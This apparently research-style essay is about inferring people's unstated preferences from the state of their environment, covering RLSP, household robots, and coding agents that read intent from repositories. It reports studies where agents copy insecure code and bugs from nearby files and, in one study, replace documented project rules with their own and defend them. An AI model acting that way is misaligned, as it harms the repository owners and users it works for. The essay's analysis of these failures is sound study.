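When AI systems write software, they now routinely infer people's unstated wishes from the state of the existing files. *Agentic Much?* (2026) defines a *coding agent* as a language model that runs in a loop with tools to complete a goal. Such an agent can open and edit files and run the program. Developers keep a program's files in a *repository*. When they ask an agent for a new feature, they usually describe only the feature, so the agent has to work out everything else they want from the files.

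Suppose Alice runs an online shop and asks an agent to add a page where customers can download their receipts. In her repository, every function name begins with a verb, a test expects the program to round prices down, and the program pauses for two seconds before each call to the bank. The naming pattern is probably a convention that Alice wants new code to follow. The test may show the behaviour she intends, or it may preserve an old mistake. The pause may be a leftover, or it may stop the bank from rejecting payments, in which case the agent must not change it.

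Like the language models that tidy shelves, a coding agent has no explicit likelihood. It produces the code that its training makes probable, given the files it has read. Researchers can't look up a wrong assumption about the repository's authors and correct it, as they can with T in RLSP, so they have to infer the agent's assumptions from its behaviour. One way is to put mistakes in the existing code and see whether the agent repeats them.

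### Does the model lack skill or follow the state?

A model may write a bug because it doesn't know how to write the code correctly. Researchers can test for this by giving it the same task with clean code around it.

*Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021) describes a test of Codex, an early OpenAI model for writing programs, on 158 short problems. Three solved examples came before each problem, either all correct or all subtly wrong, for instance because a count was off by one. Codex wrote worse code after the buggy examples, and the gap was wider for larger models. Telling it to write correct code even if the previous code contained bugs helped only a little. The paper calls this misalignment because Codex's results after correct examples showed that it could write better code. The paper also predicts that such models will continue insecure code with more insecure code,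 regardless of their ability.

The effect could be drastic in the small models of the time. *Large Language Models of Code Fail at Completing Code with Potential Bugs* (2023) reports that four models solved 41–55% of problems when they continued a correct first half of a solution, but only 0.5–3% when that half contained a potential bug. They solved 4–9% when they started from scratch, so they would have done better to ignore the buggy code.

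A model can also repeat a bug it memorised in training. Guo, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Bug Replicators*, asked seven models to write the next line at 546 places where Java programmers had once made a mistake and later fixed it. GPT-4o wrote the exact historical bug 152 times and the exact fix 151 times. The models saw only the code before the line, and the study didn't vary that code. It compared these lines with ordinary lines elsewhere, which may just be easier. It therefore doesn't show whether cleaner code there would have helped, and Guo and colleagues attribute the exact matches to memorised training data.

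*SoK* (2025) describes an experiment that gave models 200 real functions, either in their vulnerable form or after the fix. Models given the fixed versions reproduced vulnerabilities no less often than models given the vulnerable ones.

The most direct test of current agents is *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases* (Sun, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues, 2026), which gave agents identical tasks and changed only the security of the nearby code. In 96 tasks, three agents each added a web application to a repository that held up to five unrelated ones. Compared with an empty repository, insecure existing applications lowered the share of new applications that were both correct and secure by 3.4 percentage points on average, and secure ones raised it by 4.4. Existing applications whose flaws could not occur in the new one made little consistent difference, so the agents were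 copying particular patterns rather than becoming careless in general.

The effect was much larger when agents needed the existing code to do the job. Sun and colleagues took 20 places in real C and C++ projects where programmers had made memory errors, removed the code there and asked agents to write the missing part. Similar code elsewhere in the project either contained the check that prevents the error or lacked it. GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded in 91% of attempts when the similar code had the check and 42% when it didn't. The average gap across five agents was 35 percentage points. So the agents could write the safe version, but often didn't when the similar code lacked the check. These tasks have no neutral version, so the gap combines the help from good examples with the harm from bad ones. *A.S.E 2.0* (2026) uses a baseline that could separate the two, in which the model sees only the file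 it has to complete.

Instructions changed the size of the gap in the C and C++ tasks but did not close it:

| What the prompt added | Gap between secure and insecure surroundings, across the five agents |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 25 to 49 points |
| Follow the repository's structure and style | 39 to 55 points |
| A warning about existing bugs, or a reminder to write secure code | 11 to 32 points |

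In the web tasks, warning an agent about existing bugs reduced both the harm from bad neighbouring code and the benefit from good neighbouring code, compared with telling it to follow the existing style. The warning seems to make the agent give less weight to all the existing code without helping it tell which parts are mistakes.

Sun and colleagues also questioned three of the agents about the vulnerable code they had written. The agents found the flaw 70% of the time when asked to review the code, and cited similar flawed code elsewhere in 77% of cases when asked to explain it instead. Explanations given afterwards can be wrong about the cause, but these agree with the experiment. Almost no owner wants a program that an attacker can crash, so an observer that considered human error would attribute the missing check to oversight, whereas the agents treated the existing code as an example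 to follow.

### Extending poor code over many steps

In *SlopCodeBench*, Orlanski, Roy and colleagues (2026) had 15 models build programs in stages, using 36 problems with a total of 196 stages. Each stage began a new session with no memory of the earlier conversation, so the agent could learn about its previous decisions only from the code. In one program by Opus 4.7, the main function grew from 38 lines to 240, with a separate, near-identical pair of branches for each of seven options. The share of complexity in already complex functions rose in 77% of runs, compared with 53% of 473 human-run repositories, where the increases were smaller.

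The models could write cleaner code when prompted to. When the prompt listed bad habits to avoid, GPT-5.5's average on this measure fell from 0.49 to 0.21. But such prompts mostly improved the initial code and did little to slow the decline. The agents were never given a clean program to take over halfway, so we can't tell from this experiment whether the code got worse because they followed their own poor code or because each stage asked for more.

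Trivedi and Schmitt (2026), in *Does Code Cleanliness Affect Coding Agents?*, made six pairs of repositories that behaved the same but differed in cleanliness, which they defined using a code analyser made by their employer, SonarSource. They ran Claude Code 660 times on 33 tasks. It passed the hidden tests equally often in the clean and messy repositories. In the cleaner ones it used 7–8% fewer tokens, the units of text a model reads and writes, and went back to files it had already edited 34% less often. The tests checked only what the program did, so they don't show whether the new code was as messy as the old.

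Agents can also pay too little attention to a repository. *‘Serious questions’ on AI coding drift as agents miss firms' own code* (Constantin, 2026) reports the company DesignVerse's finding that unmanaged agents used firms' own code less than 60% of the time on older systems. If an agent writes a second version of a function Alice already has, it is missing a convention. The figure comes from a vendor and measures reuse rather than mistakes.

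### When machines wrote the state

In all of these cases, the agent takes existing code as a guide to what people want. That becomes less reasonable as agents write more of the code. *GitHub's own data shows coding agents opened 110 million pull requests* (Rojas, 2026) reports that more than 40% of pull requests (proposals to change a repository) on GitHub in September 2026 began as an agent's draft, up from 17% in March. This figure doesn't measure lines of code, and GitHub counts only agents it can detect. Google said in April 2026 that AI generated 75% of its new code, up from 50% the previous autumn (EconoTimes, *Google Says AI Generated 75% of Its New Code*). In a survey by Sonar, programmers and their managers estimated that AI had written or significantly assisted 42% of the code they contributed in 2025. Nobody has measured the share for the whole industry.

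Suppose ten functions in Alice's repository open files, and none checks that the customer has a right to the file. If Alice wanted such checks she would forget one in 20% of functions, and if she thought them unnecessary she would leave one out 90% of the time. How much the ten functions reveal depends on who wrote them:

| How the ten functions came about | Odds that Alice thinks the checks unnecessary, from even odds |
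|---|---|
| She wrote each one separately | 3.4 million to 1 |
| She wrote one and copied it nine times | 4.5 to 1 |
| An agent wrote them without instructions about checks, and nobody read them | 1 to 1 |
| An agent wrote them, and she approved each after a quick look that would catch one unwanted omission in ten | 3 to 1 |
| The same, but her review would catch half | 1,000 to 1 |

An agent that assumes the first row applies when the third does will mistake a machine's habit for a strong human wish. The last two rows show that approval is also a human action, and that its value as evidence depends on how carefully people review. Careful review is getting harder. Rojas reports that 87% of pull requests with detected agent involvement change several files, compared with 79% of other pull requests.

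Code that nobody chose or read reveals little about what its owner wants, even if the code is good. Machine-written code can be as good as people's by some measures. *Not All Agents Are Equal* (2026) found about the same density of defect-prone patterns in agents' public pull requests as in people's. A smaller share of the agents' requests contained any security warning sign (2.9% against 4.6%), although Claude Code's rate was 9.5%.

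It is often hard to tell who wrote what in a repository. Repositories usually keep a history of *commits*, or saved changes, each with an author's name. In principle, an observer can get the past horizon, the starting state and the number of people from this history, which a hallway doesn't have. But *Long-horizon autoformalization of a core theorem underlying MIP\* = RE* (2026) describes a project to translate a mathematical proof into computer-checkable code, in which language models made all 2,778 commits. The history marks only 28% of them as an agent's work. The rest appear under people's names, partly because agents running on someone's computer used that person's account.

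Researchers are trying to recover authorship from other clues. *Fingerprinting AI Coding Agents on GitHub* (2026) describes a classifier that identified which of five agents had submitted a pull request, using clues such as how an agent writes commit messages and descriptions. Its F1 score, which combines missed cases and false alarms, was 97%. *AgenTag* (2026) warns that the submitting account is an unreliable sign of whether a person or an agent wrote a change, and reports that the code itself added almost nothing to identification. An observer with only the files and not their history may therefore be unable to recognise a machine's work.

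### Feedback from earlier agents

Sun and colleagues warn of a cycle in which each copied flaw becomes an example for the next agent. They tested only one step, so the cycle's long-run course is unknown, but their figures for GPT-5.6 Sol allow a rough guess. If every failure counts as an insecure function, a new function has a 9% chance of being insecure when its neighbours are secure and a 58% chance when they are insecure.

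If an agent's chance of writing an insecure function rises in proportion to the share of insecure neighbours, a growing repository settles at about 18% insecure functions, wherever it started. That is twice the rate with clean examples, but most functions are still secure. If agents instead copy whichever pattern is more common, a repository that starts mostly secure settles at 9% and one that starts mostly insecure at 58%. The first few contributors then decide the outcome, and a later observer would find a consistent convention that nobody had wanted. Sun and colleagues found that the effect grows with the number of neighbours from one to five, which fits both possibilities.

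### Counting only what people did

An assistant that shares a place with a person can avoid some of this error by leaving its own actions out of the evidence. Zhi-Xuan, Ying and colleagues (2024) show why in *Pragmatic Instruction Following and Goal Assistance via Cooperative Language-Guided Inverse Planning*. Their assistant assumes the person has a joint plan, covering what the person will do and what they expect the assistant to do. It infers the person's goal from how well each possible plan explains events.

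An outside observer should multiply in the probability of both parties' actions, but the assistant itself goes wrong if it does this. Suppose a robot stands still for three steps while it works out whether Alice is making tea or cooking dinner, and her movements so far fit both equally well. At each step, her plan would have the robot fetch something with probability 0.9 if she were cooking, and stand still with probability 0.9 if she were making tea. If the robot counts its own idleness as evidence, it concludes that tea is 729 times as likely as dinner, decides that she needs no help, and keeps standing still.

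The robot chose to stand still, so its idleness is not evidence about Alice's plan. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues therefore treat the assistant's actions as interventions, meaning changes from outside the process the assistant is trying to learn about. Their calculation includes the probability of each human action but not of each assistant action, though it still uses the assistant's actions to work out how the state changed. If the robot leaves a box in the hallway and Alice walks around it, her detour is evidence about her, but the box's position is not.

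In a repository, an agent following this principle would learn nothing about Alice's wishes from its own earlier functions, but would learn from her edits, deletions and approvals. Code by other agents is harder to interpret because it may reflect her wishes indirectly, for example if she told one of them to leave out the checks. A later agent needs to see that instruction, because it is the human action. The final files also don't record who wrote each change, what a reviewer looked at before approving it, or what people rejected, so the agent needs that information too.

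*Self-Improving AI Coding Agents Through Accumulated Behavioral Rules* (2026) describes a system that turns each accepted review comment from a person into a rule, such as a ban on one way of writing log messages. The system saves these rules in a file that agents load at the start of every session. Unless someone has planted text in the file, each rule traces back to an objection that a person made. The file is still only a partial record of what people want, because it leaves out anything the reviewers never noticed.

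Zhi-Xuan and colleagues tested their assistant in a gridworld and a simulated home, where it saw every action and knew which were its own. No study seems to have tested whether coding agents mistake earlier agents' habits for human wishes. An experiment could give agents two repositories with identical files but different histories, one showing that Alice left out the checks and the other showing that an unsupervised agent did. If the agents left out the checks in their own code equally often in both, they would be ignoring who made the choice.

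## Acting on an inference that may be wrong

A wrong inference about someone's preferences does no harm until a robot acts on it, and even then it may not change what the robot does. Suppose again that Alice moved in ten days ago but the observer assumes 100 days, so it assigns a 99% probability to her caring about the vase when it should assign 61%. If she cares, breaking the vase loses 300 units, while always walking round it loses the robot 100 units. The robot should therefore spare the vase whenever the probability that she cares is more than a third. Both 99% and 61% are above that threshold, so the robot should spare the vase in either case.

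If walking round the vase lost 250 units instead, the robot would have to be 83% sure before taking the long way. With the correct belief it would go straight through, but with the mistaken one it would take the long way round for months because it had miscounted 90 days.

### Adding the inferred reward to the task

A robot that has both an instruction and an inferred reward needs a rule for combining them. Shah and colleagues used a weighted sum:

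θfinal = θAlice + λ θspec

Here θAlice is the reward that RLSP infers from s0, θspec is the specified reward, and λ sets how much weight the task gets. The two rewards usually conflict. RLSP looks for a reward that would have led Alice to s0, so θAlice very likely ranks s0 as the best state, and a robot that followed it alone would tend to stand still. But people give robots tasks because they want something to change. Shah and Krasheninnikov describe chores as ways we want our house to be different from how it is.

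Suppose walking round the vase makes the robot reach the door one step later, which lowers its reward by λ, and RLSP has inferred the careful Alice's penalty of 2.35 for breaking the vase. The robot then spares the vase if λ is 2 and breaks it if λ is 3. If T was set too long and pushed RLSP towards the fanatical reward, with a penalty of about 4.7, the robot spares the vase at either value of λ. So a λ that suits one assumed past can be wrong for another. Shah and colleagues tuned λ in rooms where they had written the true reward themselves, but a household robot has no known true reward to tune against.

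The paper also tests a method that looks more principled, which gives RLSP a Gaussian prior centred on θspec so that the reward RLSP returns can serve directly as θfinal. But this prior treats Alice's own reward as probably close to the task she set, even though she set the task because she wanted the robot to change something she had left as it was. Suppose she asks the robot to empty a full bin. The prior implies that she probably wanted the bin empty all along, so RLSP explains why she left it full by reducing the weight on an empty bin. With the weighted sum, RLSP infers from the full bin that she doesn't much mind it, and the robot adds the task afterwards.

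The two methods are closely related. The Bayesian method always returns θspec plus a correction, and its prior penalises large corrections exactly as the additive method's prior penalises large values of θAlice. The methods differ in whether RLSP assumes that Alice was also pursuing θspec while she produced s0.

Shah and colleagues compared the methods in the vase, train and battery rooms by varying the width of the prior and measuring how much true reward the robot earned. A wider prior lets the inferred weights grow, which has the same effect as a smaller λ. The methods performed very similarly, with some evidence that the additive one is slightly more robust to the choice of width. The additive method also works when the two rewards use different features. With either method, someone still has to choose the number that determines when the task overrides the inferred preferences.

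### Why Shah would not maximise the inferred reward

Shah does not want an AI system to use the inferred preferences as a goal to maximise. One reason is that a system without a good model of people's mistakes can't do better than the people it learns from. It treats whatever they failed to do as something they didn't want, so it would mostly leave the world as it is. He aims only to prevent some bad outcomes and to learn more about what people want without giving them extra work.

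A reader asked Shah what would prevent a catastrophe in an AI system that included RLSP. He replied that this depended more on the rest of the system than on RLSP. If he had to give an answer, he would make RLSP part of an AI that follows human norms, though it solves none of the theoretical problems with that approach. He considered the observation behind RLSP important but could not say how it would lead to a solution to AI safety. He guessed that long recordings of many people's behaviour would produce a better reward than RLSP does, but thought RLSP's reward might be safer to maximise in one respect, because it tends to favour keeping the state the same.

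### Leaving things alone and taking on tasks

Shah's guess about safety fits a common intuition that inferring what not to do is less dangerous than inferring what to do. The dusty vase and the apples support this intuition. Suppose a robot is wrongly sure that Alice wants her vase dusty, so it skips the vase when it cleans. If she loses one unit a week and notices after four weeks, she has lost four units and can still wipe the vase clean. Now suppose the robot is wrongly sure that she wants her apples picked, when she was leaving them for the neighbours' children. It can strip 200 apples from the tree in an afternoon, and nobody can put them back. At one unit each, the loss is 50 times as large.

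But the mistaken inference that Alice wanted dust was harmless only because the robot treated it as a reason to leave the vase alone. RLSP's reward depends on the state and not on who caused it, so a positive weight on dusty vases rewards the robot for spreading dust on clean ones, and a negative weight on broken vases rewards it for stopping Alice from carrying one downstairs. To prohibit only the robot's own actions, designers have to make it apply the weight only to changes it causes, for instance by comparing each outcome with what would have happened if it had done nothing.

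Even a true prohibition can do harm if it protects a mistake. Suppose Alice took the battery out of her smoke alarm to use in a torch and forgot about it. An observer that infers she wants the alarm empty will leave it empty when it replaces the other batteries in the house. If that leaves a one in 1,000 chance of a fatal fire, and such a fire is a loss of a million units, the expected loss is 1,000 units, five times the loss from the apples. In the battery room, the robots that penalised change let the train run out of power.

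*Implicit Intelligence* (Sirdeshmukh and Wetter, 2026) includes a case where an AI agent has to change a setting that looks like a preference. A phone's owner asks the agent to connect a colleague's earbuds so that they can wear one each and listen to a podcast. The sound balance is set far to the right, perhaps because the owner hears better on that side. If the agent leaves it there, whoever wears the left earbud will hear very little. The agent passes the test only if it centres the balance. The test does not require the agent to restore the old balance afterwards, but a considerate agent would.

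Sirdeshmukh and Wetter gave 16 models 205 such scenarios, and the best model met every unstated requirement in 48.3% of them. In the 56 scenarios that involved severe and irreversible harm, such as deleting old files without checking for backups, the best result was 50%. They kept only scenarios that at least one leading model failed and at least one passed, so these rates don't show how often agents fail in ordinary use. In 156 partly successful attempts, they found that agents often acted without looking for relevant information, or changed settings without checking whether the change should be temporary. Looking first would have helped agents that changed too much as well as those that changed too little.

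### Keeping more than one reward

In the room with the far-away vase, RLSP's single best-fitting reward put almost no weight on broken vases, so the robot broke the vase. The sampling method that Shah and colleagues set aside keeps a range of rewards instead. It starts from a random reward and repeatedly proposes a small change. If the new reward has a higher product of prior and likelihood, the method accepts it. Otherwise, it accepts the new reward with a probability equal to the new product divided by the old one. Over many steps, it visits each reward roughly in proportion to its posterior probability.

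Shah and colleagues then averaged the samples into one reward, which discards most of the benefit. The value of a state is a weighted sum of its features, so a robot that maximises expected reward over the whole posterior chooses the same plan as one that uses the average weights. Suppose the observer thinks that breaking the far-away vase is equally likely to gain Alice 300 units or lose her 300. The average is zero, so the robot breaks the vase.

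The posterior is useful only if the robot uses its spread. The robot can plan for the worst reward that is still plausible, which means losing 100 units by walking round the vase to avoid a possible loss of 300. Shah and colleagues suggest this risk-averse planning, and also using the posterior to find features worth asking Alice about. But most things in a house are untested, so a robot that always plans for the worst would rarely even open a drawer.

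A posterior can also be narrow and wrong. If the observer assumes 100 days, all of its samples reflect that assumption and imply that Alice cares. Ghosal and colleagues prove a related result for people choosing among options, where the posterior concentrates on fewer rewards as the assumed β rises. In *Learning under Misspecified Objective Spaces*, Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2018) object that methods of this kind account for uncertainty about which hypothesis is correct but not for the possibility that none is.

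### Noticing that nothing fits

In an example from Bobu and colleagues, a person pushes a robot to make it stay farther away from her, but the robot can't represent any objective that involves its distance from her. An ordinary learner explains the push by changing an objective it can represent, and so learns something she didn't intend. Their robot estimates how relevant the push is to the objectives it can represent, and learns less when the relevance is low. In a user study with a robot arm, this reduced unintended learning.

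*Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (2020) applies the idea to demonstrations as well. The robot checks how well each candidate objective explains what the person did, and learns less if all of them explain it badly.

An observer could run the same check on s0, but the raw likelihood is a poor guide because it can be tiny even for an ordinary state. If a house contains 100 objects, each equally likely to be in either of two places, every arrangement has a probability of about one in 10³⁰. The observer would instead have to simulate many pasts under its best reward and check whether s0 is unusual among the results. This would reveal the error in the battery room with an assumed T of 100, where no reward explains why Alice waited until step 98. It would also reveal the error in the earthquake case if the observer's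 features include the fallen books.

The check would miss Alice's move ten days ago. A careful Alice leaves the vase intact after 100 days with probability 0.61, so an intact vase looks ordinary. The dusty vase also passes, because an observer that doesn't know dust settles can infer that Alice wants dust, which would make a dusty vase 0.9 probable.

It also matters which feature the observer checks. If Alice fills each of the ten baskets on her porch with probability 0.6, ten full baskets are the most probable arrangement, so a check on the probability of the exact arrangement would not flag them. A check on the number of full baskets would, since she would fill all ten only about six times in 1,000. Neither check would flag one planted basket.

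*Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification* describes similar limits in its own method. A rich set of candidate objectives almost always includes one that fits the person's behavior, so when the right objective is missing, the robot can mistake the mismatch for slight noise. A single demonstration is not enough to reveal the problem, which is discouraging for an observer that sees only a single state. The method also can't distinguish an error in the candidate objectives from an error in the model of the person.

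### Inferring the assumptions together with the reward

The observer can also treat T, the dynamics and β as unknowns and average the likelihoods over the values it considers possible. In this example, it starts with even odds that Alice cares and gives equal weight to the alternatives in each row.

| What the observer allows for | Belief that Alice cares |
|---|---|
| 100 days, β = ½ | over 99.999% |
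| 100 days, β = 1 | 99% |
| 10 or 100 days, β = 1 | 72% |
| 10 or 100 days, β = 1 or ½ | 74% |
| The same, but the vase may be unbreakable plastic | 56% |

Given ten days, β = 1 and a vase that breaks, the correct figure is 61%. Allowing for a few alternatives removes nearly all of the false certainty, but also most of what the observer could learn, since in the last row its estimate is only six points from where it began. An observer in a real house would be unsure about far more than three things, so it may learn very little from a single state once it accounts for them.

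The best experimental evidence concerns β, which Ghosal and colleagues also fitted for simulated people with biases that the Boltzmann model leaves out. Fitting β helped when people were short-sighted or cared only about the most intense moment of an experience, but not when they were too optimistic about their chances. An observer that knew the exact bias usually did much better than one that used the Boltzmann model, whether or not β was fitted. When people were very short-sighted, the model fitted their behaviour well, but the fit was about equally good for every candidate reward, with nearly the same β, so the observer could not identify the true reward.

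Hong and colleagues found that the inferred reward generally improves as the model of the person becomes more accurate, so even a partial correction is worth making. Joint inference of bias and preference still can't separate the two without prior assumptions about how people go wrong, and it can't infer a possibility that nobody included among its hypotheses.

### Looking at more than one moment

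A photograph of the hallway from before Alice moved in would help a great deal, because it would correct T. Yesterday's photograph would add nothing, because a vase that is intact today was also intact yesterday. Weekly photographs of the dusty vase would show dust building up and then vanishing. Dust doesn't vanish by itself, so the observer would learn both that it gathers naturally and that somebody wipes it off.

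*Inferring the Unspoken* (Xu, Yang et al., 2026) measured how much a record of past behaviour helps an AI model guess unstated household preferences. Each of its 5,000 test cases, set in simulated rooms, contained three recordings of a person's activities and a vague instruction in a new room, such as to prepare an apple. The model had to work out which of 290 preferences applied. GPT-5.5, which received the recordings as text logs, named the right one 85% of the time with the recordings and 50% without them.

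The gain in accuracy depended on the kind of preference. For rules about where things go or how to handle them, GPT-5.5's accuracy rose only from 82% to 92%, because common sense was already a good guide. For rules about order, such as cleaning surfaces before putting things on them, it rose from 19% to 78%. A single state usually doesn't show the order in which things were done. Models generally did better with more recordings, but the gains shrank, and one video model sometimes did worse with five than with fewer. The best video model named the right preference only 58% of the time, so results from perfect logs understate how hard the problem is for a robot with a camera.

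Xu and colleagues also had models write down the inferred preference before planning. This roughly halved the strongest models' planning errors, measured by the number of changes needed to turn the plan into the correct one. GPT-5.5's average error fell from 14.0 to 7.5, compared with 5.0 when it was given the correct preference. Writing the preference down also lets people catch a wrong inference before the robot acts, though the study didn't test this. Alice can read "Alice wants her vase dusty" and object, which she couldn't do if the preference were stored as a list of weights.

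A longer record doesn't correct a mistake that people repeat. If Bob is too busy all year to tidy his room, every photograph will show it messy.

### Asking the person

Lindner and colleagues conclude that information from the state can't completely replace other ways of telling a system what to do. Asking Alice a question could correct a wrong T, wrong dynamics or a wrong β, even if the robot doesn't know which is wrong. But the robot has to decide when a question is worth interrupting her for.

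Suppose asking Alice a question loses the robot 5 units, and the other figures are as before. If the robot correctly puts the chance that she cares about the vase at 61%, then without asking it would walk round the vase and lose 100. If it asks, it loses the 100 only if she says she cares, so its expected loss is 61 plus 5, or 66, and it should ask. If it mistakenly puts the chance at 99%, its expected loss from asking is 99 plus 5, or 104, so it doesn't ask. The mistake about T has made the robot too sure of its belief to ask the question that would correct it.

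Shah and colleagues suggest that the robot could instead ask whenever the inferred reward conflicts with the task. In the hallway, the two rewards favour different routes, so the robot would ask however sure it was. But θAlice favours s0 and nearly every chore changes s0, so the robot would need some threshold to avoid asking about nearly every chore.

A robot's choice of question also depends on its model of the person. Ghosal and colleagues simulated a robot that could request a demonstration, a choice between two examples, or a signal to stop, and that picked whichever it expected to be most informative. The simulated person was very poor at demonstrating and very good at comparing. A robot that assumed β = 1 for every type of feedback chose its questions badly and learned much less than one that knew the true values. In the study with seven people, estimating β was especially useful when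 the robot chose its own questions.

Alice can only answer questions about what she knows. *Instructions Are Evidence, Not Objectives* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) examines 100 real sessions in which people worked with coding agents. In 56% of them, the first instruction left out requirements that later proved necessary. The agent could have inferred 52% of the useful later requirements from the project. In the paper's example, a shop owner whose checkout keeps timing out asks for a module that retries the payment. The logs show that the bank has usually taken the money already, so a simple retry would charge the customer twice.

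Liu and colleagues built 64 tasks of this kind in software and research. Each had five requirements that an agent could discover in the project, and the first instruction covered at most two. Eight leading models of mid-2026 succeeded on 61–83% of tasks when the instruction included all five requirements. With the partial instruction, first-attempt success fell by 53 to 67 percentage points. Models met 16 to 34 percentage points more of the requirements when the prompt told them to treat the instruction as evidence than when it told them to follow it literally. Having them write a plan first didn't raise the success rate.

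The agents could also ask a simulated user questions, and the user reported a problem after each failed attempt. The agents fixed 45% of the reported problems on the next attempt and 15% on the one after, but left 40% unfixed. The most common failure was to fix the reported incident without fixing the underlying rule. A household robot that made this mistake would replace Alice's vase when she complained and then knock over her lamp.

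Liu and colleagues also examined 100 failed attempts. In 25, the agent replaced a rule documented in the project with one of its own and defended it across attempts, which is close to acting on a false preference. In ten, the agent followed the user's mistaken belief even though the records contradicted it. So an agent can go wrong by trusting the person too much as well as by trusting its own inference. The tasks reward agents for finding requirements that really exist, so they can't show how often looking for requirements would lead an agent to protect something nobody wanted.

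### A vase that passes every check

Suppose Alice's brother wants to keep the robot out of the hallway. He knows it will avoid anything fragile, so he puts a vase there an hour before it arrives. The table compares this case with three earlier mistakes.

| Safeguard | Alice moved in 10 days ago, not 100 | Observer doesn't know dust settles | Earthquake broke the vase | Brother planted the vase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
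| Whole posterior | Misses | Misses | Misses | Misses |
| Check for poor fit | Misses, unless the starting state rules out 100 days | Misses | Catches if it also checks the books | Misses |
| Joint inference | Catches if 10 days is on the list | Catches if settling dust is on the list | Catches if it gives earthquakes enough weight | Catches if planting is on the list |
| Earlier photographs | Catches with one from before the move | Catches with a series | Catches with one from just before and one from just after | Catches with one from that morning |
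| Asking Alice | Catches | Catches | Catches | Catches if she knows the vase isn't hers |

The planted vase leaves the world in the same state as a vase that Alice has protected for 100 days, so an observer that considers only Alice's own actions has no reason to be suspicious. The robot could take a photograph or ask her, but if it is 99% sure, it has little reason to do either.

One remedy is for the robot to ask Alice about a few randomly chosen preferences that it is sure she has. If it were 99% confident in each of 20 preferences and she rejected five, it would know that its confidence was far too high, even if it couldn't tell which assumption was wrong.
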